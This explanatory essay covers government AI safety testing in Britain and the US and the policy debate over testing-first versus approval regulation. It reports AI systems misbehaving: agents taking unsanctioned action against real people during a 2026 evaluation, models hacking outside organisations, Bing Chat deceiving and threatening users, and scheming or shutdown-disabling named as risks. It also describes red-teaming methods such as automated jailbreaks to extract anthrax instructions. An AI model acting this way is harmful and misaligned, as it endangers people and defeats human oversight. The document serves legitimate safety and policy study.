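# Government-funded safety testing of AI systems as evidence for policy

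## What government testing programmes do and which ones exist

A state testing programme is a government-funded body or scheme that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities or behaviour. Most of this testing is of frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. Britain and the United States each founded such a programme in November 2023, and several other countries have followed.

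The founders were responding to officials' dependence on AI companies for evidence. An official deciding whether a new model calls for a law, a warning to hospitals or extra spending on cyber defence needs to know what the model can do, and the people who know most about it work for the company that built it. They trained the model, ran the first tests and chose which results to publish, and their employer would bear the cost of any new rule. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who created the British programme, says in The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* said at the founding that people were learning to build powerful systems faster than they were learning to make them safe, so the first step was to understand better what the systems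 could do.

### How a test runs

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes its testing methods in detail in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024). Its tests of OpenAI models in autumn 2026 show some of the steps in practice.

The testers begin by choosing a model and getting access to it. The AI Security Institute (AISI) concentrates on systems likely to match or surpass the best existing ones. One rough guide is the amount of computing power used in training, which tends to increase capability, though the institute admits that this could miss other risky systems. Anyone can test a model that is already on sale, but testing one before release, or with deeper access than a customer gets, requires the developer's cooperation. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes one such test, in which the institute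 ran OpenAI's model before its public release with its cyber classifiers turned off. These filters block unauthorised hacking, so turning them off let the testers see what the model would attempt when nothing blocked it.

The testers then decide which dangers to look for. In 2024 AISI gave priority to misuse (chemical and biological weapons, and hacking), to effects on society such as the manipulation of beliefs, and to systems that act on their own in ways that might limit human oversight. It chose these because the possible harm was large or because government knew things that outsiders did not, as in national security. For each danger the testers try to write down how an ability of the model could lead to harm: who the attacker is, what that person lacks, and which part of that the model could provide. AISI calls this risk modelling, and it shapes the test. If the worry is an inexperienced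 attacker, the prompts should read like an inexperienced person's, and AISI suggests taking them from real conversations between such users and AI systems. If the worry is hacking, testers can conclude little from a low score in one branch, because AISI found that models' performance varies greatly between branches. When an ability is too dangerous to test directly, the testers use a harmless proxy task and have to show, with the help of experts in the field, that it is a good substitute.

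The cheapest way to measure an ability is to put questions to the model in bulk. A second language model marks the answers against an expert-written rubric, and the testers calibrate those marks against human experts' marks. In a harder kind of test, researchers give the model a task with many steps and put it inside a "scaffold", software that supplies tools, a prompting procedure and error handling. The AI Security Institute (AISI) often uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. Scoring is automatic, because the model either finds the flag or doesn't. A cyber range is a bigger version, with a whole simulated network to break into. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) used a new range, Zero Energy, which imitates a company network that has been through a security design review. Its builders planted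 no way in, so a model has to discover one.

A raw score from any of these tests means little without a baseline. AISI compares each model either with other leading models or with people doing the same task, who are experts or novices depending on the danger in question. Choices about the human baseline can change the result: whether the volunteers may use the internet, how long they have, and whether they have any reason to try hard.

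A test can also understate what a model can do if the testers do not get the best out of it. Testers try to prevent this through elicitation, which means drawing out the most a model can do. They reword the prompts, adjust settings such as how varied the model's answers are, train the model further on the subject, get around its refusals, or give it better tools. If they tune a model on the same tasks they use to score it, the score comes out too high, so AISI uses separate tasks for tuning and scoring. In 2024 the institute said it had a long way to go before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a well-motivated attacker might.

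Automated tests resemble ordinary use only loosely, and AISI warns against drawing strong conclusions from them alone. It also uses two methods that involve people. In red-teaming, people or programs act as attackers and try to make a system do harm. An expert may take the model through the known steps of a particular crime, or may start from a broad goal (AISI's example is "make a lot of money") and see how far the model gets. This gives a much fuller picture than a question set, but it takes many hours of skilled work, and the experts usually go through each scenario only once. An uplift trial compares how well people do a task with and without an AI system, for instance by giving one group the model and the other only a search engine. These trials are slow and need careful design. They are useful partly because they show which level of ability should cause concern, and cheaper automated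 tests can then be used to check later models for it.

Testers also attack safeguards, the measures that stop a model from being used for harm, such as trained refusal or a filter. The New York Times watched four of AISI's experts try to get instructions for making anthrax from a chatbot. It refused, so they ran an algorithm that sent it thousands of automated prompts, and eventually it produced a list of materials and a recipe. This was a stress test, which uses deliberately severe or hostile conditions to show how a system fails. The results of safeguard tests are easy to confuse with those of ability tests, which measure something different. The Zero Energy runs had the cyber safeguards disabled, and AISI notes that they therefore do not show how the models perform in public use, where the safeguards are on.

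All this has to fit into the time a developer allows before release. In 2024, AISI planned to start with automated tests, which take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. It would spend another week or two on hand-built elicitation, new attacks and some expert red-teaming only if the results were surprising or concerning. A large jump in ability or a worrying finding at that stage would lead to full red-teaming and perhaps an uplift trial, which can take several weeks. AISI described this as its ideal, not yet its settled practice. It did not know how well quick tests predict the results of thorough ones.

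Testing carries some risk. In its list of published work, the AI Security Institute records a 2026 incident in which AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. For the pre-release test of GPT-6 Astra, the institute used a tool in which language models simulate the whole setting, so that nothing the tested model did could reach a real computer.

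The last step is to report the results. The AI Security Institute (AISI) published a summary and a technical report on GPT-6 Astra. In April 2026, Anthropic held Claude Mythos back from the public because of its hacking ability, and AISI published its findings on the model six days after Anthropic announced it. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* brings together two years of results. But the institute keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies, so the published record shows only part of what ministers and developers learn.

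### What happens to a result

Test results can help developers fix their systems. AISI's red team tells the company how it broke in, and the company tries to fix the fault and reports back. Xander Davies, who leads the team, told The New York Times that companies "actually strengthen their system with us". His team had recently needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. The exchange is voluntary, since the institute cannot order a company to fix anything.

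Results can also inform ministers and officials when no rule obliges them to act. In late November 2026, AISI's directors warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they said they were highly uncertain about this. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Burnham cited this conclusion to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. The same day, he announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and a push for international agreement on four guardrails when Britain leads the G20 in 2027 (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Individual test results also reach other parts of government. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’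 the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience after the Zero Energy test.

The remaining use, which most of the policy argument concerns, is as a trigger, a test result that sets off a regulatory or spending decision under a rule fixed beforehand. Officials argue about the threshold in advance, and the decision then follows from the result. In 2024 AISI wrote that it had begun to identify capability thresholds, abilities that point to severe risk and "should trigger certain actions", and that it aimed to define in advance which test results would count as crossing them. It had no power to attach consequences to those thresholds.

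Triggers differ from approval regulation, such as drug regulation, in which a product may not be sold until an authority accepts the evidence that it is safe. The New York Times observes that governments have largely not built anything comparable for AI, and AISI judged in 2024 that the science was too young for its tests to certify a system as safe.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British programme grew out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street, where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Sunak that AI's abilities were accelerating. The government set up a Frontier AI Taskforce that year and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, at an international summit at Bletchley Park. According to *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit*, an account by the law firm Pinsent Masons, the institute was to develop and run tests, do research on testing,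 and give early warning of the most concerning risks. It would not label any system "safe" or "hold responsibility for any release decisions". It has been called the AI Security Institute since February 2025.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it answers to ministers. In a 2025 letter, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, promised to keep both Houses of Parliament informed of its work. AISI says it has over 100 technical staff, who come from technology companies, universities and the intelligence agencies. Those below the senior leadership earn up to £145,000, and some turned down far higher pay at AI companies.

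By May 2026 the government had committed £360 million to the institute. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million in October for research, technical standards and testing new systems.

AISI has no regulatory power. It works through voluntary arrangements with developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and its researchers do not receive information about how the leading models are trained. That did not change in November 2026, when Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. AISI is also due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

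### The American centre

The American programme has had three names. It began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence, and federal bodies are adopting it. *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024), a NASA explainer since revised, cites Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026 as the reason for NASA's change of wording. CAISSI's documents therefore use "SI systems" where others write "AI systems".

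NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes a centre that makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests for what it calls demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Other duties are more about competition between states. The centre assesses foreign systems, looks for backdoors and other covert behaviour in those of adversaries, and represents American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments. It has tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The developer of an open-weight model has published its trained parameters, so anyone can run or alter it, nobody can recall it, and a state programme can test it without permission.

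CAISI receives $10 million a year, which ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's annual budget. One director left within days in April 2026. The next resigned in July after three months, and Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, became acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House.

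By August members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular systems performed. It still publishes guidance. NIST lists practices for handling incidents during training and testing, and a draft on running uplift trials, which is open for public comment until 22 February 2027. The centre also has an agreement with the General Services Administration to help evaluate AI systems when federal agencies buy them, so its tests could inform spending decisions.

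Like AISI, the American body CAISI depends on developers' consent. The campaign group ControlAI proposes to establish CAISI permanently by law, move it out of the Commerce Department and give it the authority to enforce safety standards.

### Other countries and joint testing

At the Bletchley summit, ten countries and the European Union agreed with nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, that government agencies would test new models before and after release. Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have since formed institutes similar to the British one. Several of these institutes meet in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which publishes agreed practices and open questions and met in Seoul in July 2026. An international exercise in 2025 tried out ways to test AI agents for fraud, cyberattacks and leaks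 of sensitive information.

The British and American institutes have worked together more closely than any others. They signed an agreement in April 2024, and late that year they jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of the hacking ability of another model, Kimi K3. AISI also reached understandings with Australia and Germany in 2026, and Burnham has since offered AISI's expertise to other countries.

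## The case for testing first and regulating on the results

Nobody is required to act on the results of the British or American testing programmes. Some legislators and researchers would make testing compulsory and delay permanent rules until the results are available. On this view, a state testing programme exists to produce evidence, and the legislature then decides how to respond to it.

### Why start with evidence

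Testing first appeals partly because people who disagree about the danger can still agree on a test. Suppose one senator puts the chance that next year's models will help a novice make a dangerous virus at 1 per cent, and another puts it at 30 per cent. They are unlikely to agree on a licensing law, but both could vote for an uplift trial on a harmless stand-in for the task. Each could say beforehand what result would change their mind. Both have a reason to want the trial, because each expects it to support their view.

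Both American parties already support basing policy on evidence. Donald Trump signed the bipartisan Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act in 2019, and the Biden administration told federal agencies in 2021 to base decisions on the best available science and data. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) finds a common logic in directives from two administrations with sharply different views of regulation.

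Rules written after testing may also fit the danger better. Without test results, legislators may restrict harmless systems and miss dangerous ones, or regulate the model when the weak spot is elsewhere, such as at the firms that sell biological materials.

OpenAI and Anthropic each know how their own unreleased models behave, but neither can routinely examine the other's. A government body with access to every company's models could run the same tests on them under the same conditions and learn whether a dangerous behaviour comes from one company's training or appears in every model of that generation. A behaviour common to all of them is a better reason for a law than a fault one company can fix itself. Voluntary access gives a government only some of this information, so people who want evidence before regulation may still want compulsory testing.

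### Evidence for policy, and policy for evidence

Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 19 co-authors made an academic version of the argument in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in Science in July 2025. They argue that a government that acts early may adopt measures that prove useless or unnecessary, while waiting for stronger evidence may leave people exposed. They therefore propose that governments use policy to produce the missing evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also supports this approach, which it calls "evidence-generating policy", on the grounds that AI evaluation is not yet a rigorous science.

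Fields differ in what they accept as evidence. Health policy relies on randomised trials and observational data, while economic policy also accepts theory and forecasts. Health researchers have formal systems for grading how far to trust a body of evidence, and Bommasani and colleagues observe that work on an equivalent for AI has barely begun. They recommend focusing on marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. For example, a chatbot that recites a textbook on poisons adds little risk.

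They also report that in mid-2025 AI was already causing harm through scams, sexual abuse imagery, bias, unreliable answers and breaches of privacy. The evidence was only partial for large effects on jobs, AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control, and experts' predictions about these differed widely. The evidence on hacking has since grown much stronger. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that by October 2026 AI companies had disclosed several cases in which their frontier models hacked outside companies and government websites.

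Bommasani and colleagues want governments to encourage testing before release, by developers and by trusted outsiders. They want testers to publish who paid for the work, how much time and access they had, and whether they were free to report bad results. But they do not think testing is enough, because a model's effect on society depends on how people use it. So they also ask for public disclosure of companies' safety practices and a system for reporting harm after release. They want legal protection for independent researchers, who can lose their accounts or face legal action for bypassing a model's refusals in order to measure the risk of misuse. Where the evidence is already good, they would act on it now, for instance by making software more secure, which would help against hackers with or without AI.

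The case for testing first is not an argument for delay. The authors recall that tobacco companies used inconclusive studies to hold off regulation. They also point to if-then protocols, common in fiscal and disaster policy, which set off a response when a specified condition is met. These let people who disagree about when the evidence will arrive work together on what to do if it does. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) discusses the objection that demands for evidence cause delay.

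### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), a U.S. Senate bill, is the fullest attempt to write this position into American law. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced it on 29 September 2025. It would set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program in the Department of Energy. Its stated purpose is to give Congress the data it needs to make regulatory decisions "on the basis of empirical testing".

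The bill applies to any system trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, such as single multiplications. Ten thousand chips, each doing a thousand trillion operations a second, would need nearly four months to do that many. The energy secretary may propose a different definition, but it takes effect only if Congress enacts a joint resolution, which normally requires the approval of both chambers and the president's signature. This stops the department from expanding its own authority. It also makes the threshold slow to change if developers find ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Bommasani and colleagues warn against relying on training compute alone for similar reasons.

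The programme would collect data on the likelihood of an "adverse AI incident". The term covers loss of control, weaponisation by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, "scheming" (an AI system deceiving the people who run it), and significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets. It also covers attempts at any of these. Some of the definitions are very broad. Loss of control includes any case where a system behaves contrary to its instructions, which on a literal reading includes a chatbot answering in French when asked for English. The bill has no severity scale to distinguish that from an agent disabling its own shutdown switch. Damage to labour markets depends on how many employers adopt a system, which a laboratory test can't measure.

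Every covered developer must take part and hand over any materials the secretary requests. These may include the system's code, training data, weights (the trained parameters), the software that runs it, and details of its training and architecture. This is far more than Britain's AI Security Institute gets.

Nobody may deploy a covered system until they have met those duties. "Deploy" means giving anyone outside the developer's custody access to the system, and expressly includes open-source release. Violators face a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit. At the minimum rate, ten days of fines would equal CAISI's yearly budget.

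The ban does not cover a company's internal use of its own model. In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that regards superintelligence as a threat to everyone, objects to this gap and wants developers to disclose their plans before they begin training and before they use a system internally. The bill may give the department slightly more power than MIRI acknowledges, because it defines a developer to include anyone who has taken steps to start a training run, and the secretary can ask a developer for information at any time. But the bill does not require companies to announce training runs, so the secretary would have to know whom to ask.

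The department would have 90 days from enactment to set up the programme. It would offer standardised and classified tests, using methods at least as strong as the jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards) expected in the real world. These would include attacks by red teams with the expertise of sophisticated malicious actors. The department would also arrange, "to the extent feasible", classified assessments by independent third parties and blind model evaluations. The bill does not define "blind", but in ordinary scientific use it would mean that the people judging the results do not know whose model they are looking at, which removes one source of bias. Each developer would get a formal report on the risks the testers found and the safety measures they assessed.

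Within 360 days of enactment, the secretary must send Congress a detailed recommendation for permanent federal oversight and update it at least once a year. In it, the secretary must analyse the test results, use them to recommend standards, certification and licensing, propose ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing, and say whether oversight needs a new agency or more money. The programme would also prepare options, up to and including nationalisation, in case artificial superintelligence seems likely to arise.

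**The end date.** The programme stops seven years after enactment unless Congress renews it.

The bill sets no pass mark. A company that refuses to take part may not release a covered model, but one that takes part and hands over everything the secretary asks for may release a model that did terribly in every test. The bill also doesn't make developers wait for the tests to finish. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, is therefore wrong to describe developers as submitting information for "testing and approval", because the bill contains no approval step. *Review* (2025), a post on the blog Chemical Facility Security News, is more accurate. It grants that the department would get no power to regulate developers, but calls the duty to supply information, with its penalty, a "de facto regulatory scheme" and predicts that it would certainly grow into active regulation. That prediction has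 some basis, because the department could keep asking for documents, and a release would be unlawful while any request went unanswered.

Supporters see the same design as a first step. MIRI values it as a proof of concept for mandatory evaluation and as a way to build the government's technical capacity. FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* includes an endorsement from Brad Carson, president of the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation. Carson argues that if Silicon Valley is right about what it is building, Congress has to get serious about oversight, a conditional claim that a person can accept without holding any forecast about AI.

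### Where the bill stands

The only action on S. 2938 listed on Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 2938*, is its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican on that committee, joined in March 2026 as the only cosponsor besides Blumenthal, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026). She also put the same programme into a much larger draft bill, summarised in her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*.

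The hacking incidents of 2026 gave the sponsors a new argument. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported in September on a letter in which Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote and wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". Two weeks later Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, ruled out committee action on AI safety before the November election. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quotes him expressing frustration that the two parties had not agreed on a separate bill. At a hearing on 30 September, Blumenthal again urged support for S. 2938, but Hawley promoted a new bill that would make AI companies liable for reckless design. S. 2938 will lapse if it does not pass before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

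Some senators would regulate without waiting for test data. Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that negotiators were debating a law that would make companies responsible for designing safe AI products and give the federal courts a role.

### Building dangerous models to learn about them early

S. 2938 would test whatever companies decide to build. Samuel Hammond's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (Foundation for American Innovation, May 2023) instead calls on the American government to train models "far more powerful than what is currently economical by private actors", including models it has reason to think dangerous. Companies train what they expect to sell, so many possible systems go unexplored until they become cheap enough to be worth selling. A government that paid for those training runs itself would learn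 what such models can do years before they reached the market, giving legislators those years to prepare.

The work would take place in government data centres with no connection to outside networks. Hammond models his safety levels on those used in biology laboratories. In the green tier, companies carry on with low-risk work that uses or extends existing models. In the orange tier, for models somewhat beyond the best of the day, they disclose their plans in confidence, accept testing and outside audits, and keep the weights private. The largest training runs fall in the red tier and may take place only in the government centres. The amount of computing could set the boundaries between tiers, though Hammond expects the thresholds to fall if training becomes more efficient. The centres would also host experiments that he considers too risky for a private company, such as training models to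 behave badly in order to study how they fail.

Hammond thinks several billion dollars would achieve a lot. He compares the upper estimate for training GPT-4, $200 million, with the $24 billion in today's money that the original Manhattan Project cost. But private spending on computing has grown enormously since 2023, so a government that wanted to stay years ahead of the companies would now have to pay much more than he estimated.

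The proposal addresses a real problem with testing finished products: the evidence arrives at about the same time as the danger. But the project would get evidence earlier by creating the danger earlier. Hammond accepts that it might leap straight to a superintelligence, and would rather this happen under controlled conditions. If controlling such a system is as hard as the pessimists believe, he argues, then either humanity is doomed anyway or the project will supply "a non-speculative basis for shutting it all down". He leaves out the possibility that the project itself causes a disaster that would otherwise have come later, or never. He would presumably reply that such systems are coming whatever governments do, since he thinks a worldwide crackdown on AI research is implausible. A reader who doubts that they are coming regardless has much less reason to accept the risk.

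Containment also seems harder than it did in 2023, because agents acted against real people during the AI Security Institute's 2026 test. The air gap in Hammond's project would be a stronger barrier than most tests have, but the project's models would also be more capable.

### If the results are unclear, or Congress does nothing

If the Department of Energy reported that a model deceived its operators in 2 of 1,000 simulated tasks, one senator might find this reassuring. Another might calculate that a model doing a million tasks a day would deceive someone 2,000 times a day, if the simulation is a fair guide. Both would accept the test and its result but still disagree about the law. The broad definitions in S. 2938 make this sort of outcome likely, because a count of "incidents" that mixes trivial disobedience with serious deception can support either reading. Agreeing on a test is most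 useful when legislators also agree, at least in part, on what would follow from each result, and the bill leaves that for later.

Congress might also receive a clear report and do nothing. S. 2938 does not require it to vote on the secretary's plan, and companies that take part can keep releasing models in the meantime. Under approval regulation, by contrast, a product stays off the market until the authority decides.

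The events of 2026 are a rough test of how Congress responds to evidence. Public proof that AI agents could break into real systems brought Republicans and Democrats together on several proposals, but it did not lead to a quick vote on S. 2938. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026) reports that a Republican objection blocked a different AI safety bill when Virginia's Mark Warner tried to advance it. Opponents mostly cited the harm regulation could do. House Speaker Mike Johnson did not want to "smother American innovation", and at the September hearing Senator Joni Ernst worried about falling behind China. A test report would not resolve either concern. It could bear on Trump's claim that the danger of AI taking over the world is a hoax, since that is at least partly a question of fact. A few weeks before an election is a poor time to judge how Congress treats evidence,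 but the sponsors' theory depends on legislators whose main doubts are about the facts, and many of the people blocking action have other doubts.

Testing would still have some value if Congress did not act. Developers could fix the faults found in testing, and officials could issue warnings, as Britain's National Cyber Security Centre did after a test of GPT-6.2 Astra. If Hawley's liability bill became law, the reports might also matter in court, because a company warned of a risk would find it hard to plead ignorance, provided the court could see the classified report. All of these uses depend on good testing, and S. 2938 provides no new money for it.

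The timetable is also tight. If the department took its full 90 days to start, it would have nine months to test systems, draw conclusions and design a permanent regime, and Congress would then need time to legislate. Britain's institute tested both GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra in a single autumn, so the models in the report could well be out of date by the time of a vote, and the yearly updates would help only if Congress were ready to use them.

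Secrecy makes it easier for Congress not to act, because voters would have no way of knowing that it had received a classified warning. Blumenthal said the programme would give the public the information it needs, but the bill requires reports only to developers and Congress, and much of the testing would be classified. There are good reasons to keep some results secret, such as a working method for attacking a power grid.

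## The case for requiring proof of safety before release

Under S. 2938, a developer could release a model whose test results were still unclear. Some people instead want to keep a model off the market until its developer has shown that it is safe enough, which means unclear results would delay its release.

Who has the burden of proof matters most when test results are unclear. If a model reliably coaches novices through making a virus, testers can easily make a recommendation regardless of who has the burden. A model that deceives its operators in 2 of 1,000 simulated tasks is harder to judge. If the public has to prove danger, the developer can release that model and wait for somebody to show that the deceptions matter. A developer that has to prove safety must hold the model back, which gives it a reason to pay for the research that would settle the question.

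### How waiting for evidence can keep it hidden

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), the AI researchers Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue against waiting for more evidence before regulating AI. They were responding to several people who had called for such evidence. Governor Gavin Newsom of California had vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, saying that regulation must be based on empirical evidence. The venture capitalist Martin Casado opposed departing from existing rules until researchers understood AI's marginal risk. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, in an essay published the year before their Science article, wrote that highly committal policies should require a high standard of evidence for the risks that motivate them.

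Casper and colleagues reply that demanding evidence before passing any law can be self-defeating. Companies hold much of the evidence and have little duty to release it, so a government that waits for it may wait a long time.

They also distrust the demand for evidence before action because of who has made it before. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without reasonably positive evidence. In 1990 Fred Singer argued that climate science was too uncertain to justify drastic action. The paper prints both passages beside one from the members of Congress who opposed SB 1047, with the subject blanked out, and invites the reader to guess which is which. S. J. Green, who ran research at British American Tobacco and helped to organise its campaign of delay, later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

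Honest doubt and paid-for doubt can sound the same, so we can't tell from the quotations which kind AI's sceptics have. Tobacco is also an awkward precedent for the most extreme risks, because the industry was disputing existing findings. By 1965 the US surgeon general had reported that smoking causes lung cancer, but in February 2025 nobody had comparable findings on AI-enabled biological attacks or loss of control. Climate change and the ozone layer are better precedents, because scientists predicted the damage before anyone had detected it, and the prediction led people to look for it. But all the historical cases in the paper turned out to involve real harm, and a fair count would also include false alarms.

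The complaints about the existing evidence on AI are harder to dismiss. Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft launched Bing Chat in February 2023, the chatbot sometimes deceived and threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the decisions that led to it. Byrne (2026), the MP who chairs the House of Commons business committee, gives a newer example in his transcript *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. He told the prime minister that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an evaluator had published on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

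Researchers also tend to study what they can measure. It is fairly easy to train a model not to insult an ethnic group and to check that the training worked. The same model may still associate that group with worse jobs or character traits, which is much harder to detect. Casper and colleagues cite a 2024 review that found that many tests meant to measure harmlessness mostly tracked a model's general capability. A model could therefore seem safer on those tests only because it had become more capable.

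A clean record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before the launch that destroyed it, and according to the paper, those successes helped lead engineers to neglect warnings. Nine successes are weak evidence of safety, because a shuttle with a one-in-ten chance of disaster on every flight would still have a 39 per cent chance of completing nine in a row (0.9 to the power of nine).

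The remaining biases come from the researchers. They work mostly in a few countries, and Western research on fairness has concentrated on race and gender, which leaves out much of what divides people in India, such as caste. A study of 100 influential machine-learning papers from 2008 to 2019 found an overwhelming emphasis on performance over users' rights or ethical principles. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta each ranked among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS 2023, a leading AI conference. Most of these biases would make AI look safer than it is, but some incentives could make it look more dangerous. A company may gain customers from a reputation for building frighteningly powerful models, and a researcher with a grant to look for hazards has a reason to find them. Fuller disclosure would help correct errors in either direction.

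### Duties to investigate and disclose

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a rule requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a ban, but they think it is a reason to introduce a labelling rule sooner, because people rely on the label to find out what they are eating.

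They list 15 goals, which are all process rules. Governments would set up institutes to study AI risk, and developers would register frontier systems even if they never meant to release them. Developers would also document each system's purpose, how much computing they used and where, how they protect the weights, and whether they have a shutdown procedure. They would assess the risks, have an independent third party assess them, say what they were doing about them, and keep reporting after release. They would have to report serious incidents and label AI-generated content, and the law would forbid them to punish whistleblowers. The authorities would see all the documents in full, and the public would see redacted versions. They judged in February 2025 that the European Union fully met nine of the 15 goals and that Britain met one, because it had an institute.

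The other goal is to give companies a legal reason to document risks. At present a company can be better off not writing its concerns down. The paper quotes legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a design fault may later help an opposing lawyer, and it cites *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981) as a precedent for companies losing cases over risks they had discussed internally. If every developer had to produce a risk assessment, a court could compare one company's with its rivals', and the company with the least thorough assessment would find its conduct hardest to defend. The paper predicts that companies would then compete to be thorough. They might do so for harms that lead to lawsuits, but the incentive would be weaker for a disaster too large for any company to pay for, or one that nobody could trace to a particular model.

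Developers may object to the cost. Casper and colleagues answer that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already publicly committed to the most burdensome measures, such as risk assessments. This answer is weaker for smaller developers that have made no such commitment. Another objection is that disclosure rules lead to stricter rules, as Chemical Facility Security News predicted of S. 2938. Casper and colleagues agree that this happens, but reply that it would mean the information had persuaded legislators to act. They see no case for shielding a democracy from facts about the products it uses.

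These duties fall well short of approval regulation, because a developer could meet all of them, report in its published assessment that its own model is dangerous, and release the model the next day.

It is also close to what Bommasani and colleagues later recommended in Science. The dispute was partly about trust. Casper and colleagues point out that the earlier essay did not disclose the commercial ties of five of its 17 authors, including Meta's vice-president for AI research. A note added in October 2024 says that several authors had unlisted affiliations but does not name them.

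### How a power to refuse produces evidence

Approval regulation makes developers wait for a regulator's decision. The usual model is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) explain in *An FDA for AI?* that such a regime works because the regulator both requires a firm to test its product and uses the data to decide whether the firm may go on to the next stage. Many laws require testing without giving a regulator that decision. For example, President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, made developers report certain test results but gave nobody the power to block a release.

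The veto matters because a firm left to itself stops testing when it is satisfied, and a regulator is usually harder to satisfy. Suppose a hypothetical company expects $1 billion in profit from a new model and puts the chance of a serious accident at 2 per cent. An accident would cost the company $5 billion and everyone else $100 billion. A thorough trial would cost $200 million.

The company's expected loss from an accident is 2 per cent of $5 billion, or $100 million, so a $200 million trial would cost it more than it saved, even if the trial removed the whole risk. The company therefore skips the trial and releases the model, leaving everyone else with an expected loss of $2 billion. If a regulator could refuse any model that had not passed such a trial, a company that saw a 90 per cent chance of passing would pay the $200 million, because it would expect about $900 million in profit.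 But if it put the chance below 20 per cent, it would drop the model, which might have been safe.

Carpenter and Ezell add that drug companies depend on a stream of approvals, because new drugs, still under patent, earn more than old ones. A firm with a good reputation at the FDA has a better chance of approval and can expect a shorter wait, so it has to consider its next product too. AI developers would probably feel this pressure at least as strongly, because they release new models so often.

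The veto also lets the regulator influence how firms test. Firms need results the regulator will accept, so they follow its rules on method, including the sequence of trials from basic toxicity checks to tests on patients.

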